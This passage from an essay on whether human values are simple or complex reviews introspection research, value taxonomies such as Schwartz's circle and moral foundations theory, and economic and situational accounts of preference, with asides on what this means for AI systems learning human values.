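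Nisbett and Wilson argued that people know no more about their own choices than an observer could guess. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing each person's choices to someone else, who earned money for estimating the weights correctly. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists made predictions for homes that were too low. They predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and the senior faculty among them predicted 0.32.

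People may even have some awareness of their biases. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (2025), Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues gave 727 people tasks that produce 11 well-known biases, including the halo effect, in which liking a person improves one's opinion of their other qualities. Participants' reports of how much each bias had affected them correlated with the actual effects at between 0.3 and 0.45. These correlations are far from perfect, but much higher than one would expect from Nisbett and Wilson's account.

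Attention may partly explain the difference from the older experiments. The people choosing homes knew from the start that they should notice how they were choosing. Morris (2025) suggests in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* that people overlook many of their mental processes, just as they overlook things in plain sight, because they are attending to something else. If so, people could notice many of these processes by paying attention.

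Still, choices from a table are easier to introspect on than most choices in life. The researchers had already named everything that could matter, and the stakes were low. They warn that people may be less accurate, or less honest, about social choices, where they may not want to know their own biases. The experiment also does not distinguish terminal values from instrumental ones. People seem to know fairly well what they weigh when they choose, but they may not know why it matters to them. A person who correctly reports that size mattered most may have wanted room for children or a way to impress guests.

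### The mind's press secretary

There is an evolutionary reason to expect people to be wrong about their own motives. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers argued that animals gain by deceiving one another, so selection favours the ability to detect deceit. Signs of nervousness give liars away, so selection should also favour some self-deception, because people who don't know their own selfish motives can't reveal them.

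Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this idea in a 2019 experiment. They gave people an intelligence test and told some of them that they could later earn money by persuading others that they had done well. Those people became more confident about their results before they had met anyone to persuade, and people who were more confident were more persuasive.

Robert Kurzban, an evolutionary psychologist, developed the idea in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). He thinks the mind consists of many specialised parts that do not share all their information. He compares the conscious part that talks to a press secretary, though we tend to think of it as the president. A press secretary explains the government's decisions without making them, and can deny an embarrassing fact more convincingly if nobody has told her about it.

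Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the snow, but he immediately explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

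This shows that the part of the brain that produces speech can explain an action without access to its cause. But neither the patient nor Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had anything to gain from their mistakes. *Self-Knowledge*, a review by psychologists, distinguishes such gaps in self-knowledge from those that arise because people are motivated not to know something. Trivers and Kurzban explain only the motivated gaps. They would expect people to be accurate about kitchens but inaccurate about generosity, loyalty and fairness, where a good reputation is valuable. Morris and colleagues did not test these, though they are among the main items on any list of human values.

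### One motive reported as many

People say they give to charity to help others, yet they give more when someone is watching and rarely check how much good a charity does. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson suggest that donors are partly advertising their generosity to possible friends and partners. They think a similar wish to impress others helps explain why people buy expensive medical care for relatives, go to university, collect art and argue about politics. People usually explain all five activities by compassion, health, learning, beauty and civic duty. If the activities all served the wish to impress, these five apparent values would really be one motive, and human values would be simpler than they look.

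Simler and Hanson say that hidden motives operate alongside noble ones, and that people underestimate how large a part the hidden ones play. People can also confuse a motive with its evolutionary function. Compassion might have evolved because it attracted allies, even if compassionate people want only to help. To show that a donor's real motive is reputation, one would need evidence that the donor loses interest in giving when nobody could ever learn of the gift.

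Even a single wish to impress might take a long time to describe. Courage, wit, piety, good taste and knowledge of wine can all impress people, depending on the time, place and company. An AI that had to satisfy the wish would need to know what people admire, and that would include much of the original list.

### Wanting, liking and approving

People may report their values incorrectly. It is also unclear what a correct report would describe, because the parts of the mind that seem to reflect a person's values can disagree.

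The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting something and liking it depend on partly separate systems in the brain. He and Terry Robinson removed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from parts of rats' brains. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips at the taste of sugar, as rats do when they enjoy something. Electrical stimulation of another part of the brain made rats eat eagerly, but their faces showed no extra pleasure. Robinson and Berridge think something similar happens in addiction, when people crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

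In 2011 the blogger Scott Alexander distinguished approving from wanting and enjoying. To approve of a desire is to be glad to have it and to think of it as part of oneself. The three can occur in any combination. A person might approve of visiting a difficult relative without wanting to go or enjoying the visit, and might want and enjoy gossip without approving of it.

Wanting, liking and approving would each produce a different list of values. Behaviour mainly reveals what people want, and their feelings reveal what they like. When researchers ask people about their values, the answers probably reflect what they approve of. Approval is the closest of the three to endorsement, but it is not the same, because a person may approve of something without much thought. If Kurzban is right, approval may also be the most affected by concern for reputation.

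### Behaviour without a goal

Alexander raised a more radical doubt in another essay from 2011, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. He imagines a robot that moves forward, scans the area with a camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue. An observer would say its goal is to rid the world of blue. But when a grey projector displays a blue hologram, the robot fires uselessly at the hologram and ignores the projector. Someone could suggest another goal, such as not seeing blue, but the program contains only an instruction to fire at whatever looks blue, and no goal.

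Alexander then gives the robot a human-level intelligence that can watch its behaviour but cannot read its program. This intelligence might well conclude that its goal is to destroy blue things. *The limits of introspection*, an essay in the same series, cites Nisbett and Wilson to support the idea that people invent their own goals in much the same way.

Some human behaviour resembles the robot's. During a power cut, people keep flicking light switches that they know won't work. But a thirsty person who finds one tap broken will try another, then a shop, then a neighbour. The robot never does anything like this. When people find new ways to get the same result after the old ones fail, the simplest explanation is that they want the result.

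The question of whether human values are complex doesn't apply to behaviour that has no goal behind it. A robot's entire program might be "fire at what looks blue". That description is short and complete, but we can't learn from it what the robot would want if it were more powerful. If much human behaviour is like this, people's values would depend on how they decided to interpret their habits once they noticed them.

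### How goodness could feel simple

Reports of many noble motives may make values look more complex than they are, but Yudkowsky describes how introspection can also make them look simpler. When the brain judges how good something is, a person is aware of the judgment but not of the calculation behind it, and the judgment feels like a simple property, much like redness. People may therefore assume that they could easily tell an AI to create the good kind of happiness and not the bad kind, or that it could learn the difference from a few examples. But the boundary between the two kinds may be far more irregular than the one between red and blue, and may take far more examples to learn.

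People can choose the more attractive of two faces much faster than anyone could write down a rule that predicts their choices. Most of Johansson's participants felt that two seconds was long enough to choose.

Yudkowsky's point removes a reason to think that values are simple, but does not show that they are complex. Sweetness also feels like a single property, and it does depend mainly on one type of receptor on the tongue. The feeling is the same whether the process behind it is simple or intricate, so we cannot learn which by introspection.

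Morris and colleagues needed at most nine weights to describe how people chose a home or a film, but this doesn't show that the motives behind those choices are simple. The weighted attributes included the quality of a film's plot and dialogue, which people who had already watched the film scored in advance. Judging whether a plot is good is much more intricate than adding up the scores, and the weights don't describe how the viewers made that judgment.

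### Whether people can value only what they comprehend

In 2025 a writer on LessWrong argued that human values must be simpler than the brain processes that produce them. To pursue something, people have to be able to think about it, so they can care only about things they can comprehend. The writer also thought that fairly simple factors determine how easily people comprehend something. An AI that understood those factors could identify the kinds of things people might care about and avoid disturbing them, without learning anyone's values in detail.

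A critic replied that people often judge things without understanding how. They can tell whether a film is good or a meal is delicious, but they cannot describe how their brains reach that judgment, and any reasons they give come afterwards. They also may not know what they would think of films unlike any yet made, even if they can judge the ones they have seen. The further an AI moved from familiar cases, the less it could rely on simple extrapolation.

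The writer answered that people can comprehend a thing without knowing how it works. A prehistoric hunter could value a spear and understand how it behaved without knowing about atoms. Likewise, people can value delicious food without knowing what happens in their brains when they taste it. The brain process that judges the food delicious could count as part of their ability to comprehend.

This answer preserves the claim that people value only what they comprehend, but it weakens the conclusion that their values are simple. Let M be the brain processes that judge films, food and faces, and let V be a person's values. Given M, V may have a short description, such as "food that this brain finds delicious", so K(V|M) may be small. Without M, the description has to explain what counts as delicious, and K(V) may be almost as large as K(M). If comprehension includes M, people can value only what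 they comprehend and still have values as complex as M.

The argument is more convincing for its author's modest purpose. An AI that leaves people's food, surroundings and brains much as they are does not need to know what makes a meal delicious, because it can let people keep judging for themselves. An AI that designed new foods could still ask people to taste them. The short description fails once the AI can change the brain, because it could then provide "food that this brain finds delicious" by serving sawdust and altering the brain to enjoy it.

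## How many basic values psychologists find

Psychologists have tried to count human values by asking large numbers of people what matters to them. Some have found two basic values and others more than thirty. Much of this difference comes from how researchers choose their questions and analyse the answers.

### How a questionnaire produces a number

Participants usually rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "It is important to me to help my family". Researchers then calculate the correlation between each pair of statements, which is high if people who agree strongly with one tend to agree strongly with the other. Finally, a statistical model groups statements that correlate closely, and the researchers count each group as one value.

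Suppose a short questionnaire has two statements about kindness to family and friends and two about justice for strangers. The answers correlate at 0.6 within each pair and at 0.35 between the pairs. Principal component analysis, a common method, finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variation between people, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The four sums here capture as much variation as 2.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 statements.

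A popular rule is to keep only the sums that capture more variation than a single statement does. By this rule the questionnaire measures one value, perhaps "concern for others". A researcher who wanted to capture at least three-quarters of the variation would keep two sums, because the first captures only 58% (2.3 out of 4).

The result also depends on the number of statements. With k statements on each theme and the same correlations as before, the second sum captures as much variation as 0.4 + 0.25k statements. That is 0.9 for two statements per theme and 1.15 for three, so the popular rule finds one value in the first case and two in the second, even though people's values are the same in both.

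### Schwartz's circle

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed the best-known list in 1992. It has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for people one knows, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review from January 2026, found that researchers use Schwartz's theory more than any other model of values.

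Schwartz thought earlier lists, including one of 36 values by Milton Rokeach, were more or less arbitrary. He was more interested in how values relate to one another, and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both stimulation and hedonism. Values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, tend to conflict. The circle has two dimensions. One contrasts openness to change with conservation, which includes security and tradition. The other contrasts self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, with self-transcendence, which includes benevolence and universalism.

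In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values. For example, they split universalism into tolerance, concern for justice and care for nature. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested this version on 53,472 people. Participants read 57 one-sentence descriptions of other people, three for each value, and rated how similar they were to each person.

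The researchers then mapped the values, placing those that correlated closely near one another. In the combined data, all nineteen appeared in exactly the order Schwartz had predicted. The maps for all 49 individual groups matched the combined map well on the first dimension, and 40 matched it well on the second. Only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match. Many of the groups were convenience samples, but it is still impressive that the order held up across so many languages and countries.

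The evidence for nineteen values is weaker. Answers to the three statements about humility met the researchers' standard for consistency in only four groups. In about half the groups, the model did not clearly separate achievement, wealth and power over other people. These values were less distinct in less developed countries, and Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where life is precarious. If so, the number of values differs from place to place. The number also differs between questionnaires, since a 21-item version used in a large European survey separates only seven of the original ten.

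Results from China have also changed. Oyserman notes in *Values, Psychology of* (2015) that China was an exception when Schwartz first tested his ten values on teachers and students in 20 countries. But in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025), Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the newer questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and found that it measured all nineteen values consistently.

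This is not necessarily a problem for Schwartz, who compares the circle of values to a colour wheel. In his view, values shade into one another, so there is no correct number of them, just as there is no correct number of colours. Researchers can divide the circle into two parts or nineteen, depending on how much precision they need.

Two dimensions can map many different values, just as two coordinates can locate every town in France without describing what is in the towns. Someone devoted to protecting wildlife and someone devoted to protecting refugees might both score high on self-transcendence but give to different charities. Before drawing the map, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's scores. The map therefore shows which values people rank above others, and someone could consider both stimulation and security very important even though the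 map shows them as opposed.

### Moral foundations

Schwartz's list includes values as different as pleasure and religious devotion. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, covers only moral values. According to the theory, evolution prepared people for several kinds of moral concern, and each culture builds its own morality on them. The original five foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

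The case for a separate concern with purity includes both Haidt's interviews about harmless incest and differences between political groups. American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Several later studies have found the same pattern.

The original questionnaire did not separate the foundations well. A five-factor model fitted the answers better than a model with one or two factors, but it usually fell short of conventional standards of fit. A British study suggested that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might be enough. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found support for five factors in 30 societies, although individual statements related to the foundations differently across societies.

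In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They split fairness into equality (everyone should get the same) and proportionality (people should get what they earn). They wrote 116 statements and cut them to 36, six for each foundation, over several rounds of testing. They dropped statements that did not fit their own foundation or that also fitted another. In a final sample of 3,902 people from 19 countries, the remaining statements fell into the six intended groups.

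The evidence for splitting fairness into equality and proportionality is good. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.21, and ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. So in Belgium, how much people cared about equal shares was almost unrelated to how much they cared about rewarding merit.

But Atari and colleagues settled on six concerns before collecting any data, and then removed statements that did not fit clearly under one of them. Their results show that these six can be distinguished in people's answers, but don't rule out others. A team that had also written statements about honesty and liberty might have found eight.

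The results also depend on how the statements are worded. Three of the six equality statements say in slightly different ways that everyone should have the same income or amount of money. On a scale where 1 is a very close fit, these three fit the equality group at 0.81 to 0.88, and the other three at only 0.38 to 0.54. The two statements that fit purity best are about chastity and virginity, while one about treating the body as a temple fits authority better than purity. So "equality" and "purity" are rather broad names for what the questionnaire mostly measures.

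*Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (May 2026) summarizes the evidence fairly. It concludes that research does not fully support either five or six foundations, but does support distinctions between norms about harm, fairness and loyalty.

### One template of harm

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray think that all these moral concerns share one underlying pattern. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017), they illustrate it with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Nobody knows what gishing is, but readers assume it was wrong, because someone did it deliberately to a vulnerable person who suffered. In their theory, people compare acts with this template of an agent harming a victim, and the better an act fits, the more immoral it seems. To seem immoral, the act must also break a norm and arouse negative feelings.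 Schein and Gray regard the moral foundations as categories, like genres of music, rather than separate mental mechanisms.

Harm here means whatever people perceive as harm. Anita Bryant, who campaigned against gay rights in the 1970s, believed such rights would destroy children's souls and the American family, and eventually lead to anarchy. Supporters of moral foundations theory would say she cared about purity. Schein and Gray answer that she condemned impurity because she thought it would hurt people.

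Much of the dispute concerns acts that seem wrong but harm nobody. Schein and Gray cite Royzman and colleagues, who found that many participants did not believe the siblings in Haidt's story would be unharmed. In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray report three studies of disgusting acts, including supposedly harmless violations of purity. People who felt more disgust condemned the acts more strongly, but in many cases this link vanished once the researchers accounted for how harmful people thought the acts were.

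This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schein and Gray also think that people who judge an act immoral come to see it as harmful. If disgust caused the condemnation and people saw the act as harmful only afterwards, perceived harm and condemnation would still be correlated. In other experiments, with participants from the United States and Greece, judgements of wrongness also depended substantially on whether an act seemed unjust, impure or disrespectful of authority.

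The theory does better at explaining political disagreement. In twelve studies, Womick, Kubin and colleagues asked people whom they consider especially vulnerable to harm (*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, 2026). The answers usually explained the link between politics and moral judgement better than the moral foundations did. The possible victims fell into four clusters, which the researchers call the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine.

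Schein and Gray think a single moral template can produce many values, and they compare it to a sheet of origami paper, which can be folded into endless shapes. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, likewise argue that many values can arise from one moral mind, because what people perceive as harm depends on their culture. The template fits in a sentence, but predicting a person's judgements from it also requires knowing whom they regard as vulnerable, what they count as damage, and which causes they believe in. If T is the template and J is the person's moral judgements, K(J|T) may therefore be nearly as large as K(J).

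### Morality as cooperation

The Oxford anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry begins with the problems that morality might solve. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, describes several kinds of situation in which people do better by cooperating. For example, two people who want the same field can avoid a fight if both respect the claim of whoever had it first. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) derive seven moral values from such problems: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

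They predicted that every culture would approve of all seven. To test this, they collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from ethnographic records of 60 societies around the world, and looked for signs of approval or disapproval. They found 962 signs, and 961 of them were of approval. The exception came from the Chuuk people of Micronesia, who could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that the thief feared no one. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

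The result is good evidence against the idea that morality varies without limit, but the method made approval rather easy to find, because the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted. On average, the records for a society contained evidence of only 4.4 of the seven values, so for many societies the prediction went partly untested. An independent coder agreed reasonably well with the researchers about six of the values but poorly about fairness, because the coder had also counted ordinary sharing. The three then settled their differences by discussion.

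The study cannot show that there are exactly seven moral values, because the coders did not look for others. Curry's list overlaps only partly with Haidt's. Curry and colleagues complain that Haidt's moral foundations theory has no separate place for family, returning favours, bravery or property, but they do not recognise care or purity as distinct kinds of morality.

Curry and colleagues also think the seven values serve a single standard. They argue that people condemn one form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a greater one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. But a purpose can explain a set of values without being what anyone cares about, as with Deep Blue's 8,000 parts, so the monist conclusion that people value only cooperation does not follow. The ethnographies describe nine conflicts between helping family and helping the group, and present both as good.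 We should expect this if people value each for its own sake, although people who cared only about cooperation might also feel torn when they could not tell which choice served it better.

### What a short list leaves out

Even a list that fits the data well leaves out much of what affects people's answers. In a simple factor model, a person's answer to statement i is xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ, where f is the strength of the general value, λᵢ is how closely the statement reflects it, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. If all scores are standardized, the general value accounts for a share λᵢ² of the variation in people's answers. For the care statements in the revised moral foundations questionnaire, λᵢ is between 0.64 and 0.74, so care accounts for roughly 41% to 55% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise, such as misreadings and passing moods, and some probably reflects more specific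 concerns, such as a particular sympathy for people who are grieving.

Researchers who start from everyday life find a longer list. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin, Kurt Gray and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 posts from an online forum where people describe something they did and ask whether it was wrong. They identified 29 kinds of dilemma by reading posts, then trained a program on 5,090 labelled examples to find them in the rest. Thirteen kinds each appeared in more than a tenth of the posts. The most common, in 44%, was doing something that a friend, partner or relative disapproved of. Others, such as telling a hurtful truth (14%), having a feeling one perhaps should not have (13%) and breaking a promise (9%), rarely feature in moral psychology.

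Yudkin and colleagues sorted the 29 kinds of dilemma into six themes by meaning. They deliberately avoided factor analysis because it groups things that occur together, and a story about deliberate harm seldom also involves accidental harm, although both are about harm. Some of the 29 kinds overlap. For example, someone who misses a friend's wedding after promising to come has broken a promise and also failed to do what the friend expected. Different dilemmas may involve the same value, so 29 is not a count of values either.

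Questionnaires are worst at detecting the values that people share most widely. If everyone gives the highest rating to a statement such as "I would hate to be in constant agony", the answers don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. Researchers often discard such statements, and Atari and colleagues considered dropping any that nearly everyone rated very high or very low. Discarding them makes sense in a study of how people differ, but a machine that had to act on human values would need to take account of people's aversion to agony more than most of the things they disagree on.

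Even when people report their values accurately, their answers may be a poor guide to what they do. Oyserman reviews experiments suggesting that values influence choices mainly when something brings them to mind. People who valued loyalty and authority trusted the government more when thinking about defence spending, but not when thinking about health care.

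## Whether a few values look like many because circumstances differ

People may have only a few values, with most of the variety in their preferences coming from differences in their circumstances. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave the best-known illustration of this idea in *The Psychology of Thinking*. An ant walking home across a beach climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and leaves an irregular track that would take a long time to describe. The track is irregular because the beach is uneven, and the ant needs only a rough sense of where home is and a few ways of getting past obstacles.

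Simon thought that a machine the size of an ant would leave a similar track if it followed a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle. He hypothesised that people's behaviour also looks complex mainly because their surroundings are complex.

He hedged it in two ways. He believed the hypothesis held for the whole person but argued it only for thinking, noting that emotion and motivation seemed to require more detail about the body. He also counted most of a person's memory as part of the environment. This second hedge matters a great deal for values. A woman's love for her brother and her attachment to the town she grew up in both depend on what she remembers, so Simon would count them as part of her environment. What remains may well be simple. Pope and Turner similarly think that a short program could learn a person's values from that person's experience. But a description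 of what she cares about still has to mention her brother and the town.

### One rule, opposite preferences

Suppose that a person's utility is

U = √food + √company,

so that more of either is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The person can have three more units of food or three more of company.

| Food and company at the start | Gain from 3 more food | Gain from 3 more company |
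|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

In the first row, for example, extra food raises utility from 1 + 3 to 2 + 3, while extra company raises it only from 1 + 3 to 1 + √12. The person therefore chooses food when hungry and surrounded by friends, but company when lonely and well supplied with food. An observer who ignores the starting point will record that the same person prefers food to company and company to food. If the observer repeats the test for every combination of whole amounts from 1 to 9, the same utility formula will produce 36 preferences for food, 36 for company and nine ties.

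Two people in different circumstances can follow the same rule and look as if they have different values. A hermit who walks to the village every evening to talk and a host who slips away from a party to eat may have the same tastes.

However, the rule still contains two values, food and company. Diminishing returns only explain why a person's preference switches between them. Circumstances reduce the number of values only if the apparent values are really responses to the same thing. For example, someone may crave adventure after a dull year and security after a frightening one. Schwartz put these values on opposite sides of his circle, but this person may just like a moderate amount of excitement and be correcting toward it. Nobody can tell which is the case from the person's choices without also knowing how much excitement they already had.

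### Fixed tastes and changing prices

The most ambitious version of this view comes from economics. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as unchanging and the same in everyone, and explain all differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes.

To make this work, they distinguished what people buy from what people ultimately want. A household wants basic "commodities", which it produces from purchased goods, its own time and its skills. Its utility is U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is the amount of one commodity. Nobody sells these commodities, but each has a "shadow price", the cost to the household of producing a little more of it.

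Stigler and Becker use music as an example. People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker say that the listener wants music appreciation, and produces it from listening time and a trained ear. Practice trains the ear, so each hour yields more appreciation. This lowers the shadow price of appreciation, and the listener consumes more of it, as people do when the price of any good falls.

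Heroin has the opposite effect. The commodity is euphoria, and each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. If the same amount of euphoria comes to require twice as much heroin, and the addict settles for a quarter less euphoria, heroin use rises by half. The addict takes more heroin and enjoys it less, even though his tastes haven't changed. Fashion is a way of producing social distinction, which is scarce, so when other people buy the latest clothes, a person has to spend more just to keep up.

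The theory predicts behaviour as well as explaining it. For example, it predicts that a tax will barely reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good but greatly reduce use of a beneficially addictive one. It also predicts that people in rich countries will pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are the same.

But Stigler and Becker admit that they have partly translated unstable tastes into variables in the production functions. A full account of the music lover must now describe how listening trains the ear, and they say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. The translation makes the description shorter if the same few functions explain a great many habits, but not if every puzzling habit needs its own commodity and function, because a list of functions just as long then replaces the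 list of tastes.

Stable tastes also aren't necessarily simple. Stigler and Becker put no limit on m, the number of commodities, so even if they are right that one utility function describes everybody, that function could still be very long.

### One value behind opposite choices

Psychologists have tested whether the same value can lead people to act in opposite ways. In *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) measured the values of 1,724 people, most of them in the United States, and then described three choices to them.

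In the first, participants considered hiring an immigrant for a computing job. They all read that he was suited to the job. Some also read that other employers had discriminated against him, and others read about accusations of sexual harassment. In the discrimination group, attitudes to hiring him were 0.46 points more favourable, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point participants scored on a scale of concern for equality and justice. In the harassment group, they were 0.32 points less favourable for each extra point.

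The second choice was whether to share a car with a stranger. People who valued their personal safety liked the idea more if reviews called the driver careful (0.22) and less if he seemed to have come straight from a party (−0.28). The third choice concerned a training course. People who valued following rules liked the course more if students had to memorise the material (0.16) and slightly less if the teacher welcomed controversy (−0.08).

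Egalitarians shared a value but had read different information about the immigrant, so an observer who didn't know what they had read might conclude that they were divided. People also brought information of their own. When the description gave no hint about the driver's habits, those who valued safety still opposed the ride (−0.31), presumably because they already thought riding with strangers was dangerous.

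Countries can differ in the same way. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite research in which saving water was a typical example of environmentalism in Brazil but not in the United Kingdom, while the reverse was true of choosing greener transport. Lists of what environmentalists do in the two countries would overlap less than their values do.

This is good evidence that a list of preferences overstates the number of values. But the beliefs that connect values to actions are not all factual. An environmentalist can change their mind about whether electric cars pollute less than petrol cars without changing their values. For most of history, though, people who believed in fairness saw nothing unfair in keeping women out of politics. Some of them were wrong about what women could do, but others disagreed with us about what fairness requires. Their view of what fairness requires is part of their values,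 so a description of those values has to include it.

### How stable ratings are from one setting to another

If the same few values operate everywhere, people should rate them similarly in different parts of their lives. In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) asked adolescents in Israel and Germany how important achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction were to them as family members, students and citizens. One statement they rated was "as a student, it is important to me to be creative".

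Among the 2,008 participants from the majority population, the average correlation between ratings of the same value in two roles was 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. So participants who cared more than their classmates about politeness at home usually cared more about it at school too, but there were many exceptions.

Some of the inconsistency is probably noise. When 48 adolescents took the questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, their two sets of answers correlated at only 0.49. Daniel and colleagues take this as evidence that roles matter, because participants' answers for different roles were no more consistent than answers given 24 days apart, even though they rated all the roles in one sitting and could remember their earlier answers. But a questionnaire this unreliable can't show very stable values even if people have them. The three questions about each value had an average internal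 consistency of 0.65. Dividing the correlations between roles by that figure, the standard correction for unreliability, raises them to roughly 0.65 and 0.80. By this estimate, values are fairly stable from role to role, though not fixed.

The surprising results came from children of immigrants to Germany from Turkey or the former Soviet Union, who also rated the values as members of their ethnic group. Those who cared more about conformity in that role tended to care less about it in their other roles, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.41, and the same was true of self-direction. Minority groups in Israel did not show this reversal.

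Daniel and colleagues suggest that these adolescents experience conforming to their ethnic culture as independence from German society. If so, a single wish for independence explains both ratings, much as the single formula √food + √company explains opposite choices. But the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and it needs another assumption to explain why minorities in Israel differ.

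### Preferences made at the moment of choice

In the cases discussed so far, circumstances determine how people express a settled value. Some psychologists think that people often have no settled preference and construct one when asked.

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, review several findings that suggest this. How much people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available at the time. Their judgements of how severely a court should fine a wrongdoer are inconsistent unless someone supplies a scale. People may also change which of two products they choose when they are offered a third that they don't want.

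One proposed mechanism is decision by sampling, a theory in which people judge how good something is by ranking it against whatever examples come to mind. Someone who remembers two people who earn less than they do and six who earn more will place their own salary a quarter of the way up. If a school reunion had brought different people to mind, they would feel differently about the same salary.

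Constructed preferences are weak evidence for either side. The mechanism's short description doesn't show that values are simple, because it describes how a person reaches an answer. That answer depends on which examples they happen to remember. As with Scott Alexander's robot that fires at anything blue, we can know the whole procedure without learning what the person would want if they saw things more clearly. Constructed preferences make people's choices more varied without adding to their values, and they make it harder to say what those values are.

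### Choosing without a common scale

Walasek and Brown explain inconsistent choices more systematically. Most theories of choice assume that people can score every option on one scale, such as utility. Walasek and Brown think there is no such scale. They think that people compare options with respect to a particular "covering value", and that the covering values have no common measure.

Suppose a university has to choose between two lecturers. One scores 62 on a measure of research influence and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. The university can easily tell who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But according to Walasek and Brown, there is no higher-level value called "academic quality" that it could use to judge whether 22 points of influence are worth more than three points of teaching.

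If covering values can't be traded off, people can only compare options by which ranks higher on each value. They could then choose by counting wins, but this leads to reversals. In one of Walasek and Brown's examples, somebody ranks three flats on seven criteria, including rent, size and location. Flat 1 comes first on three criteria and the others on two each, so the person chooses Flat 1. When Flat 2 goes off the market, Flat 3 beats Flat 1 on four of the seven criteria, so the person now chooses Flat 3, although neither flat has changed. No utility function that gives each flat a fixed number can reproduce both choices.

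Walasek and Brown concede that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists. Their most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people chose between flats that differed in rent and distance from the city. When participants could answer that they were unable to compare the flats, they did so almost 20% of the time. Some of them may not have wanted to make the effort, and in the remaining cases participants did compare the flats. A study by Morris and colleagues, in which people chose homes, gives mixed support. If attributes can't be traded off, one would expect people to rely on a single attribute, but only about half of the participants did.

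Incomparable values need not be complex. A person who wants chips when hungry and a sorbet when thirsty may have no exchange rate between the two needs, but "satisfy whichever need is stronger" describes the choices well. Walasek and Brown think that in everyday life it is usually clear which covering value matters. The values would need a long description only if different situations called for different covering values in no simple pattern. The choice between lecturers is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to write down human values as a utility function. If the university wants both research and teaching and has no way to weigh them, a function that ranks the candidates adds a comparison between the two that is not part of the university's own values.

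### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

In √food + √company, the benefit of extra company is the same however much food a person has. Many philosophers think real values interact. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that some things are "organic unities", whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Campbell Brown, 2020) discusses an example based on Kant, who held that happiness makes the world better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when they are wicked. Some invented numbers show the pattern.

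| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 4 |
| Wicked | −6 | −2 |

Happiness adds 6 in the first row and subtracts 4 in the second, so no single number can represent what it is worth.

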